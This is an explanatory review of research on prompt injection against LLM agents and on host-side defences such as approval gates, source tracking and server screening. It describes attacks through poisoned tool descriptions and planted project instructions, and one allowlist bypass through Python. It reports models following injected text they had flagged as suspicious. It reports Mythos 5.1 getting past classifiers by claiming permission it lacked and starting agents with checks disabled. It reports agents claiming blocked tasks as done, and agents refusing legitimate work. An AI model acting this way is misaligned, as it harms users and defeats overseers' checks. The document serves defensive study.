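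None of the three studies includes the Claude models in Anthropic's current documentation on refusals, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The newest models tested for simultaneous refusals were those available to Cartagena and Teixeira in February 2026, so the rates may be quite different for the models people use now.

### Why the words and the call can disagree

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training is partly responsible for models refusing in text while still making the call. Much of that training rewards models for refusing in text, and models may choose tools through partly separate internal processes. They present this as a hypothesis, since their experiments recorded only what the models produced.

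The October studies examined the models' internal activity and found a partial connection between the tendency to refuse and the calls the models made. Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern of activity that differed between harmful and harmless requests, and used it to measure a model's tendency to refuse. In all five models, unsafe calls were more likely when this signal was weaker.

Restoring the signal to its level in the chat without tools prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, almost always because the model stopped calling tools. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than whether the action is safe.

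Training a model to refuse in text can also reduce its harmful calls. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and no tool calls. In three of the models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four used the tool less for harmless requests or produced faulty output. The researchers trained each model only once, so it is unclear how reliably this training reduces harmful calls.

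### The screen and the executor

A host displays the text of a response on the screen and sends the tool calls to the executor, the code that runs them. A refusal that reaches only the screen, whether it comes from the application or the model, does not stop the call. To enforce a refusal, the host has to make execution depend on it, so that a refused call never leaves the host.

The outside rules in Cartagena and Teixeira's study stopped forbidden calls from running and removed personal data from the tools' results. They did not noticeably reduce how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the study could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 percentage points. With the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the model's reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

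In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the request was a jailbreak and that it should not help bypass security. It then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, which could decide whether the user had permission, and tried to read four passwords and keys from a live system. The outside rules blocked the calls. Without those rules, the mock tools would have returned the secrets, because they had no access controls.

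A host could treat the model's written refusal as a warning and hold any call that comes with one. This might have caught many of the calls in Nawal and colleagues' study, where the refusal and the call were in the same turn. But the host would need to wait for the whole turn before running anything and have a reliable way to recognize a refusal in prose. The warning would also come too late if the model made its calls first and declined several turns later, as could happen in Cartagena and Teixeira's study.

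### What an evaluation has to record

An evaluation based only on the model's text would count all these cases as successful refusals. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that scoring refusals and harmful actions separately isn't enough either. If a model refuses in half its runs and completes a harmful action in half, the two could always occur in the same run or never do so.

Recording the model's tool calls solves this problem but can overstate the harm, because a host may block a call after the model issues it. Cartagena and Teixeira mention preliminary observations of the opposite error, in which models reported completing a task that the rules had blocked.

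To find out what happened, an evaluator needs evidence from the server or system that receives the host's calls. A server's log shows whether a call arrived and with which arguments. The arguments are essential when an attack changes only an email's recipient. The system's final state, which some agent benchmarks score, shows whether an email was sent or a note deleted. But a lookup leaves the state unchanged, so a state check would miss most of the improper queries in these studies. The log also has to come from a server that the evaluator controls, because an attacker could falsify the log on their own server.

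The model's text still matters when the text itself can cause harm. In Nawal and colleagues' study, Mistral-7B called the web tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer without calling the tool for another 59.5%. A server log would not record those answers.

The same approach could supply the missing count for Claude Desktop. A tester could connect a current version to a harmless test server that logs every call, repeat the task many times, and record whether the refusal notice appeared each time. The share of notices with a matching call in the server's log would show how often the application displays a refusal without stopping the call.

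## How far the host decides whether an attack succeeds

A server log can show that an attacker's call never arrived, but it can't show why. The model may have ignored the planted instruction, or it may have made the call and the host stopped it. Two quantities separate these explanations. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the model issues the attacker's call, and the pass rate is the share of those calls that then execute. Their product is the attack's success rate:

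success rate = attempt rate × pass rate

Suppose injected text leads a model to address an email to a stranger in 50 of 100 runs, and the host sends 20 of those 50 emails. The attempt rate is 50%, the pass rate is 40% and the success rate is 20%. If the model never follows the injected text, the host's checks make no difference to this attack. If the host sends every email, the success rate equals the attempt rate.

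The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any attack. It does not mean that the model alone sets the attempt rate or that the host alone sets the pass rate.

### Five models and four developer kits

Yao and colleagues recorded both quantities in 1,200 runs. The user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one. The listing tool returned the notes' titles, followed by a planted instruction to delete a different note, about tax records. The researchers wrote this instruction in four styles, including a message from the account's owner, a routine housekeeping rule and an error report.

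They ran five low-cost models on the four SDKs from their live tests with a harmless task. None of these SDKs has an approval step by default. One condition used the server that only labels its deletion tool as destructive. The other two used the server that requires a confirmation flag, and the injected text named the flag in only one of them. Each model had 80 runs per condition. The table shows how many of the attempted deletions succeeded.

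| Model | No flag | Flag, not named in the injected text | Flag, named in the injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 of 80 | 58 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 of 49 | 51 of 52 | 53 of 53 |
| Mistral Small | 43 of 43 | 17 of 35 | 41 of 41 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | no attempts | no attempts | no attempts |
| Total | 180 of 180 | 127 of 169 | 172 of 175 |

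Without a flag, the models attempted the planted deletion in 180 of 400 runs, and every attempt succeeded, for a success rate of 45%. With a flag that the injected text did not name, they attempted it in 169 runs (42%) and succeeded in 127 of those (75%), so the success rate across all runs fell to 32%. When the injected text named the flag, the success rate was 43%.

The flag hardly changed how often the models tried. It lowered the pass rate, mainly for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small, which made 40 of the 42 failed attempts when the text did not name the flag. An attacker could undo almost all of this effect by mentioning the flag. Even if the attacker didn't mention it, a model could learn about it from the tool's schema or the server's refusal.

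The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of SDK. GPT-4o-mini attempted the deletion in all 80 runs without a flag, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none. Excluding DeepSeek, each SDK carried out the planted deletion in 105 to 126 of its 240 runs. This similarity is to be expected, since all four SDKs forward calls without asking.

DeepSeek's zero shows that it resisted these injections, but isn't evidence that it was cautious about deleting things. As described earlier, when the user wanted to delete the note, DeepSeek usually set the confirmation flag without being asked.

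The experiment can't show how well an approval step would have worked, because none of the four SDKs had one. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, described earlier, the paid testers allowed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and the company's classifier allowed 11%. If an approval step allowed calls at these rates, an attempt rate of 45% would give success rates of about 39% and 5%. These figures are only illustrative. People and classifiers might both allow the deletion of a note more often than the commands in that test, because it looks more ordinary.

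### One model in several hosts

Li and Gao conclude that the model's behavior mainly determines whether tool poisoning succeeds, because the hosts lack verification. Part of this follows from the equation, since if every host has a pass rate of 100%, all differences in success must come from the attempt rate. But the host could still influence the attempt rate.

Li and Gao tested three kinds of attack. One misused the host's built-in tools, for example to read a file. Another extracted the system prompt, the tool list or the conversation history. The last misused tools from other servers that act with the user's credentials. They delivered each attack in two ways, through a malicious tool description and through a false error message. With five runs of each combination, every pair of host and model had 30 runs. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of successful attacks:

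| Host | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Windsurf | 12 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Cline | 20 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Desktop | not available | 25 of 30 | not available |

On average, the model mattered more than the host, as Li and Gao say. In the three hosts that ran all three models, the totals by model range from 49 of 90 for GPT-4o to 87 of 90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the totals by host range only from 69 of 90 in Windsurf to 79 of 90 in Cline.

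Gemini's total was high even though it detected the attacks. In the part of its reasoning that the hosts displayed, it identified the planted instructions as abnormal and then decided to follow them anyway.

GPT-4o's results vary too much between hosts for the model to be the whole explanation. When a malicious tool description tried to extract the prompt, tool list or history, the attack succeeded in none of five runs in Cursor, one of five in Windsurf and all five in Cline. Samples of five often differ by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a split between none and all. If the attack had the same true success rate against GPT-4o in two hosts, such a split would occur at most about once in 500 comparisons, and the study allows only 18 such comparisons for GPT-4o.

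With GPT-4o, Cursor was sometimes the riskier host. When the description targeted tools from other servers, the attack succeeded in three of five runs in Cursor and none of five in Cline.

The most likely reason is that each host surrounds the same attack with different text. The host writes the system prompt, adds its own tools to the list and decides how much of the conversation to send. It can therefore raise or lower the attempt rate without checking any calls. Li and Gao did not test the hosts' system prompts separately, so their results don't show which part of this text changed the rate.

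### Claude Desktop with a newer model

Claude Desktop did much better in Huang and colleagues' tests than in Li and Gao's earlier study, where a poisoned description led it to misuse built-in tools in all five runs. Huang and colleagues tried almost the same attack as the adding tool described above, but Claude Desktop refused to read the files even when it had permission to access them.

Li and Gao ran Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4, while Huang and colleagues ran version 0.14.4 of it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cline's results changed in the same way. Attacks on its built-in tools succeeded in every run with Sonnet 4, but Cline refused to read the files in the later tests, which used Sonnet 4.5 and a second model.

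Two hosts from different developers thus became safer after the same model upgrade, which suggests that the newer model attempted the attack less often. Huang and colleagues also attribute the refusals to the model. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because the applications had also changed and the attacks were worded differently.

Claude Desktop's checks may have stopped some attacks in the earlier study. When a poisoned description targeted tools from other servers, the attack succeeded in one of five runs, compared with three or four in the other hosts running Sonnet 4. Claude Desktop did sometimes block calls, as described earlier, but without a log of the model's output, it is unclear whether an attack failed because the application blocked the call or because Sonnet 4 never made it.

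### Six coding agents with protections on and off

Measuring the host's contribution requires keeping the model the same while changing the host's protections. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this by running six coding agents on GLM-5.2, in 2,500 trials. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot.

Before the trials, the researchers rated 40 coding products on ten security features, using source code and official documentation. They could not determine 112 of the 400 ratings, including more than half of those for closed-source products. Excluding auto-approve, which removes a protection, they confirmed 175 cases in which a product has one of the features, and in 83 of these the feature is off by default.

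In each trial, the agent worked on a legitimate programming task in a project that contained planted material. One task was to build a scheduler that retries failed jobs. The project's maintenance notes falsely listed emptying the job queue as a necessary step, and other files contained instructions to upload secret tokens. After the agent stopped, separate programs checked whether it had done the user's task and whether the harmful effects had occurred, for instance by looking at what an outside server had received.

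A single task can have several checks for harmful effects. In this study, "attack success" is the share of those checks that found the effect, not the share of trials in which an attack succeeded. The next table gives the overall results.

| Protection | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Legitimate checks passed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requests (auto-approve off) | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4%, 77.1% |
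| MCP permissions | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3%, 73.9% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2%, 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6%, 99.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6%, 81.9% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9%, 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8%, 35.8% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100%, 80.0% |
| Filter for injected text | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0%, 83.1% |

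The rows can't be used to rank the protections, because each protection was tested on its own tasks and attacks. Some rows also cover fewer than six agents, and only gptme has a full comparison for the filter for injected text. That filter looks for explicit signs of injection in tool results and adds warnings, so it does little against text that resembles ordinary project instructions.

Most of these protections lower the pass rate by blocking calls after the model makes them. The filter and the untrusted-project setting can also lower the attempt rate, because they affect what the model reads or how it reads it. In the most extreme case, Gemini CLI would not start in an untrusted project, so it carried out no attacks but also did none of the user's work.

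### What auto-approve changes

With auto-approve on, attack success was 95.6%. There were almost no checks between the model and its tools, so this figure should be close to the rate at which GLM-5.2 attempted the attacks. With auto-approve off, attack success fell to 29.2%. If the model attempted the attacks equally often in both settings, the host let through about 31% of attempts when auto-approve was off. This is a rough estimate, because an early refusal can keep an agent from reaching a later trap.

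The average hides large differences between the agents:

| Agent | Attack success, auto-approve on | Attack success, auto-approve off | Legitimate checks passed, auto-approve off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 96.7% | 81.7% | 95.4% |
| gptme | 100% | 45.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Code | 100% | 43.3% | 94.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 100% | 3.3% | 94.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 86.7% | 1.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen Code | 90.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

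Attack success rates differ most between hosts when the hosts check tool calls, because their checks cover different actions. With auto-approve on, attacks on all six agents succeeded between 86.7% and 100% of the time. With it off, the range widened to between 0% and 81.7%, although the model and the tasks were the same. The four SDKs in the study by Yao and colleagues also gave results similar to one another when nothing checked their calls.

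Zhu and colleagues don't explain the spread. The agents may have different rules about which actions need permission, and Codex CLI may have asked for it before fewer of the harmful ones. An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. Qwen Code let no attack through, but it passed only half of the checks on the user's task. Gemini CLI blocked nearly all the attacks while completing most of the user's task.

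In these trials a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the permission requests instead of a person. It followed fixed criteria, and Zhu and colleagues caution that the results depend on this setup. Real users may do much worse. If they allowed 86% of the harmful requests, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, attacks with auto-approve off would succeed around 82% of the time instead of 29%. Someone who knew the project well might do better than the model, for example by recognising that the queue should not be empty.

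So the 66-point difference measures what a host can gain from a fairly strict approver that never tires, not what users gain from the approval prompts they see today.

### Attacks that use a permitted tool

MCP permissions limit which servers and tools an agent may use. They reduced attack success by 28.1 percentage points overall, but the effect depended heavily on the task. In two of the three tasks, the attack needed a privileged tool that the user's request did not require. Attack success in these two tasks fell from 83% to 8%, and the attacks that still succeeded were all on gptme.

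In the other task, the agent reviewed case records. The planted falsehoods arrived as ordinary business records through a database tool the agent needed for its work. They were meant to make the agent delete protected evidence and change access rights. Attack success fell only from 82% to 77% in this task, which largely accounts for the modest overall reduction because the task supplied two-thirds of the checks. A permission for `sendEmail` has the same weakness, because it covers every recipient.

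Lists of allowed commands reduced attack success from 98.1% to 50.0%. With the lists on, the rate again varied widely between agents, from 18.3% in Qwen Code and 23.3% in Claude Code to 80.0% in Codex CLI and 95.0% in gptme.

One Qwen Code trial shows how an attack can get past such an allowlist. The planted material described a harmful program as a required validation tool. Qwen Code blocked the program because it wasn't on the list, but the agent later ran it through Python, which was on the list. All the harmful effects occurred, and the agent passed every check on the legitimate task. In another trial, the agent completed the same task without running the program, so the user's request didn't require it.

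Limits on file paths gave the most uneven results. They reduced attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme. In Claude Code, however, attack success stayed at 97.5%, and in Qwen Code it fell by only 2.5 points. All four products have a feature that fits the study's definition of such limits, so a list of a host's security features does not reliably show how well it blocks attacks.

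These results show that a host can determine whether an attack succeeds when the model readily follows planted instructions, as GLM-5.2 did. They don't show how much the host matters with a more resistant model, because Zhu and colleagues varied the host's checks on a single model, and Yao and colleagues compared models without adding any host checks.

### Attempt rates of frontier models

Recent tests by model developers suggest much lower attempt rates than those of the low-cost models or GLM-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections (those arriving in third-party content), up from 96.23%. Attack success therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. The 3.77% matches the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI has also retired two older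 injection tests, including one that covered function calling, because recent models were scoring near the maximum on them.

OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used GPT-Red again in this test. Other attackers might succeed more often.

In tests by Gray Swan, an outside security company, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one newer model, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

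These figures are closer to attempt rates than to the chance of harm in daily use. That chance also depends on how often users encounter an attack and what the host does with the tool call. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments, not the likelihood of a breach in a deployed product.

The same model can also be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. In February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 given by VentureBeat, 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment produced no successful attack. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

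Opus 4.6 is no longer current, and newer models may vary less between settings. But its results, like GPT-4o's in Cursor and Cline, show that a model's attempt rate depends on its environment, much of which the host creates.

A single-attempt success rate can also mislead because it averages over different scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts. The actual success rate was still below 80% after 200, so attacks seem to have failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. A low average could likewise hide a few situations in which an attack usually works.

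A host check prevents fewer attacks when the model is very resistant. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, a host that forwards every call would carry out about 21 of 10,000 attacks. A check that lets through 31% of attack calls, the rate estimated for the six coding agents, would reduce that to six or seven. With a model that attempts 95% of attacks, the same check would prevent more than 6,500 of the 10,000. Users of hosts that run cheaper or older models therefore have the most to gain from enforced checks.

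The attacks in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* may also be harder to resist than those in the vendors' tests, because they look like routine steps in the user's own project. Zhu and colleagues did not run them on a frontier model, so the attempt rates of Astra and Mythos on these attacks are unknown.

A capable model can also affect the pass rate by getting around a check. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model got past a safety classifier or a faulty permission hook, sometimes by claiming broader permission from the user than it had. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not following an attacker. But a check that stops one model may not stop another, so a pass rate measured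 with GLM-5.2 may not hold for Mythos.

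## What an enforced check requires and costs

A host's check prevents harm only if every call has to pass it and a failed check stops the call. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists both conditions, as complete mediation and fail-safe defaults, among eight principles for designing secure systems.

### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

Complete mediation means that a system checks every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation. In an agent host, the accesses are tool calls, and the host must also check those made in overnight jobs and reopened conversations. A host that shows an approval dialog for MCP tools breaks the principle if its built-in shell tool can do the same things without one.

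The principle also requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. A host can identify the model as the source of a call, but it usually can't identify whose text led the model to write it. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism about any design that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed. An "always allow" setting reuses an earlier approval in this way.

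Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The argument for this is that designers' mistakes then do less harm and are easier to notice. If someone is left off a list of permitted recipients, the host refuses a legitimate email and the user soon complains. With a list of forbidden recipients, the same omission lets the host send a harmful email, and perhaps nobody notices. Failing closed applies the same principle by refusing a call when its check can't finish.

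### One gate for every call

A host can follow both principles by putting its checks in one function and making that function the only code that can send a call to a server. In Python, a sketch might look like this:

```python
def run_tool_call(call, request):
    tool = tool_table.get(call.name)
    if tool is None:
        return refuse("unknown tool")

    arguments = freeze(fill_defaults(tool, call.arguments))
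    if not fits_schema(tool, arguments):
        return refuse("arguments do not fit the schema")

    decision = check_values(tool, arguments, request)
    if decision == "ask":
        decision = ask_user(tool, arguments, request)

    if decision != "allow":
        return refuse("not allowed")
    return tool.server.send(tool.name, arguments)
```

The host first uses the lookup table described earlier to identify the tool and the server. It then fills in any default values and freezes the arguments, so no later code can change what it has checked. `check_values` checks the arguments against the rules about particular values and against the user's request.

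The final test passes only if the answer is "allow", so a denial, a closed dialog and an unrecognised answer all stop the call. If `check_values` fails with an error, for instance because a company's policy service doesn't respond, the function ends before sending the call.

The code is short because the difficult judgement happens in `check_values`. The check also protects nothing if another part of the host can contact the server directly.

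### Approving the call that runs

Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. An approval step is a prescript. For the judgement to cover the tool call's arguments, the dialog must show the same frozen values that the gate will send, and the host must request approval again if those values change.

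Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to show people the arguments. Volunteers decided whether to approve actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions. With the exact arguments on screen, they approved 43.3%, and the median decision took 23 seconds instead of 16. Only 20 people used each display, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Many of the forbidden actions looked harmless even with their arguments visible.

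The person's answer then has to control what runs. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed public workflows for the automation platform n8n, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject". Of 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three never checked the user's answer before they sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a post. The fourth took its rejection branch and then recorded the item as approved.

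All four workflows passed a check that an approval gate was present. A survey that counts approval steps in source code, like Majeed and colleagues', could likewise count steps whose answers have no effect. The 59 workflows were chosen from those with approval paths the researchers could interpret, so four in 59 doesn't estimate how common the fault is.

The conditions behind an approval can also change before the call runs. In one of Deng and colleagues' banking tests, the user approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorized payment went through before the agent resumed, so the transfer would now break that condition. The agent framework Agno still made the transfer in all four cases. Tying approval to arguments would not have prevented this, because the arguments matched what the user had approved. The host has to check such conditions again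 just before execution.

The opposite failure is not running an action that the user approved. When the framework CrewAI resumed certain paused workflows, it recorded the approval but never scheduled the approved step. It skipped 336 of 672 approved actions, while all 672 rejected actions stayed blocked. A repair to the scheduling code restored every approved action. Google's agent development kit dropped one of two approved cancellations when both approvals arrived in a single reply. These faults are safer than running a rejected call, but they give users a reason to turn off the approval step if approved actions keep getting dropped.

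### The altered email, stopped

Suppose the company requires approval for any message to an outside address. A host that enforces this rule could stop the email meant for Dana that a poisoned tool description redirected to a stranger.

| Step | What the host does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Finds the name `mcp_work_sendEmail` in its table | The call goes to `sendEmail` on the server `work` |
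| Schema | Compares the arguments with the schema | All three are strings, so the call continues |
| Company rule | Compares the domain in `to` with the company's own | The address is outside, so a person must decide |
| Request | Looks for the address in the user's message | The message names only `dana@work.example` |
| Approval | Shows the recipient and text beside the user's request | The user denies the call |
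| Execution | Finds no "allow" | The server receives nothing |

The host then adds the denial to the conversation, and the model can propose an email to Dana. The host treats that email as a new call and starts again at the lookup. If no user is present, the approval step does not return "allow", so the host does not send the email.

None of these steps depends on the model noticing the attack. The comparison with the request would also catch an email redirected to the wrong colleague, which the company rule would allow. The comparison still fails for a request to write to "whoever organised the meeting", which doesn't name the recipient.

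### Recording where a value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), handles such requests by recording the source of every value. It builds on a two-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed. A privileged model plans the tool calls from the user's request and never reads outside content. A quarantined model extracts values from that content but can't call tools.

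According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. A simplified plan for the meeting notes might be:

```python
event = find_event("Tuesday meeting")
organiser = ask_quarantined_model("Who organised this?", event)
notes = read_file("notes.txt")
send_email(to=organiser, subject="Meeting notes", body=notes)
```

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan. It labels each value with the sources it came from and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, which is a function that takes the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

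Text planted in the calendar entry can't add a step to this plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading the entry. The planted text can still change the value of `organiser`. But the labels record that the address came from the calendar and that only colleagues may read the notes, so a policy can deny the email.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. The banking part pairs each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks, for a total of 144 pairs. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would not include, so planning before reading is usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contains steps that the attack could exploit, such as a payment whose destination the attacker wants to change.

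With the policies off, a few attacks succeeded, including one model's failure to resist the attack in 3 of 141 runs on the 47 harder pairs. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed 18 of 48 attempts at the user's tasks (37.5%), about half as many as without them. The policies therefore stopped few additional attacks in this test, though they might help more against attackers who concentrate on changing argument values.

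The policies block so much because many ordinary tasks rely on outside data. If a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from the file, and a strict policy blocks its use. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plans can mark such a value as trusted, and used the proof checker Lean to prove security properties of its tracking. The agent completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

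In both failures, the user had told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A record of sources can't resolve that case, because the user chose the source.

### What source tracking assumes

CaMeL's protection depends on the planner reading only trusted text. *PACE* (2026), another defence based on where data comes from, targets deployments in which the planner also reads tool descriptions written by attackers. Tool shadowing relies on such a description. If the planner read the poisoned adding tool's description, it could write the stranger's address into the plan, and the interpreter would then have no reason to label the address as untrusted.

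Someone also has to write the policies. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) notes that CaMeL's policies encode the tools and environment of each domain in advance. A bank that builds its own assistant can write such policies, but developers of a general-purpose chatbot seldom can.

The tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL can fail to label a value as secret when it depends on a secret condition. CaMeL also retries blocked plans through untracked code, which can leak information across repeated attempts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and acknowledges that its implementation inherits the labelling gap. Tracking protects only the routes it covers, so it needs complete mediation as much as tool calls do.

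How much extra computation a check needs depends on its design. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A system modelled on FIDES, another source-tracking design, used 29.6 times as many because it ran the planner again with the full history at every step.

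### Learning the decision from examples

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates trusted text from outside text, but it learns which actions to allow. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a planted instruction to pay account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice but must take the payee from the user. An action is admissible if trusted text authorizes its operation and target, and either kind of text may supply its arguments.

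PROVISO is a neural network with 17.4 million trainable parameters and does not apply this rule directly. It decides after the agent proposes an action and before the executor runs it. It takes as input the trusted text, the outside text, the proposed action and an alternative. It marks each piece of text with its role, so the same sentence can count differently in a user's request and in an invoice. It then estimates the value of both actions and selects the better one, using a threshold that developers set to balance security against lost work.

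The alternative can be a refusal or another way to finish the task. In the invoice example, a refusal and a payment to account B would both defeat the attack, but a refusal would leave the bill unpaid.

With PROVISO, attackers achieved their goal in 0.28% of attacked runs on AgentDojo. The agent completed 85 of 97 tasks without an attack and 85.4% of tasks under attack. With SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist planted instructions, the agent completed one more task without an attack, but 3.46% of attacks succeeded. The main comparison includes only defended agents, so it doesn't show how much PROVISO itself reduced task completion. In a separate test of about 700 tool calls, PROVISO missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones.

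Yan and colleagues got these results by training a separate network for each benchmark on labelled outcomes from the same setting. A host's developers would need similar data for their own tools. To choose between two ways of finishing a task, the host also has to run both in a restorable copy of the environment and pay for both runs. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat PROVISO. Unlike a CaMeL policy, the network has no fixed rule that a developer can inspect.

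The AgentDojo result is also weak evidence that separating sources helps, because outside text in that benchmark reached the network as part of the two candidate runs, without its own label. PROVISO also treats the tool interface as trusted, which is a limitation for MCP. If that interface includes descriptions from a malicious server, the poisoned text enters as trusted input, as it could with CaMeL's planner.

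Source tracking can't replace the gate. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a study of how such controls fit together, points out that a tracker alone does not control every route by which data can leave. Approval tied to an exact action can also come too late if a faulty component has already discarded the source record the policy needed.

### Screening servers before installation

Both designs would be safer if poisoned descriptions never reached the model. Li and Gao's scanner, MCPInspect, examines servers before a user installs them. It checks whether the link to a server works and whether someone else could register the account that owns it. It then scans the code for places where an argument can reach a dangerous operation, and searches the tool descriptions for suspicious phrases and labels meant to attract the model's attention.

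Screening can find problems that a check on individual calls would miss. Li and Gao identified 212 registry listings whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts and 304 whose owners had renamed theirs. An attacker could claim the old account names. A call to a hijacked server can look the same as a call to the original. A host also cannot tell from an approved, well-formed call that the server's code will handle it unsafely.

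To test the code scan, the researchers inspected 41 of the 377 servers it had flagged on one registry and confirmed the flaw in 37 (90%). They did not report how many flawed servers it missed. The scan covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and it can't extract tools a server adds dynamically. MCPInspect also flagged the descriptions of 18 servers, but most of these were deliberate demonstrations. Its phrase list recognises only the kinds of wording its developers anticipated.

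A clean result also applies only to the version that MCPInspect examined. Hosts fetch new tool descriptions when they restart or reconnect, and a common way of launching servers downloads the latest version each time. Users could pin the version and screen every update, but screening would still end before they wrote a request. It can reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, but it can't take into account that the notes were meant for Dana.

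### What stricter defaults would cost

Yao and colleagues projected how three changes would affect their pairings of server tools with the 25 applications. The first two columns of figures cover destructive tools, and the last covers harmless tools that their automated scan had flagged.

| Default | Harmful tools: no enforced approval | Harmful tools: server refuses | Harmless tools: user faces a question |
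|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool has a "safe" label | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool requires a person's answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

(The refusals include cases in which the user has already approved the call in the host's own dialog.)

Showing users the questions that servers send changes little, because most destructive tools run without the server sending one. Prompting for every tool that lacks a read-only or non-destructive label does far more. The 5.4% that would remain are destructive tools that their servers label as safe. Across all 41 hosts, the remainder would be at least 10.6% once the researchers included tools that their scan had missed. Hosts could catch some of these tools by skipping the prompt only for those labelled read-only,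 but users would have to answer even more questions.

The projection assumes honest servers and counts only whether a person gets to decide. Users would also face questions about most harmless tools, so approval fatigue could offset some of the gain. Even without fatigue, stricter approval can interrupt legitimate work, as it did for the coding agents in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*.

Rules that check argument values could reduce the number of prompts users see. A rule based on labels prompts the user for every `sendEmail` call, whoever the recipient is. A gate that compares the arguments with the user's request could allow an email to Dana if the request named Dana, and prompt only for recipients it didn't name. The reduction would depend on how often users name the values they want.

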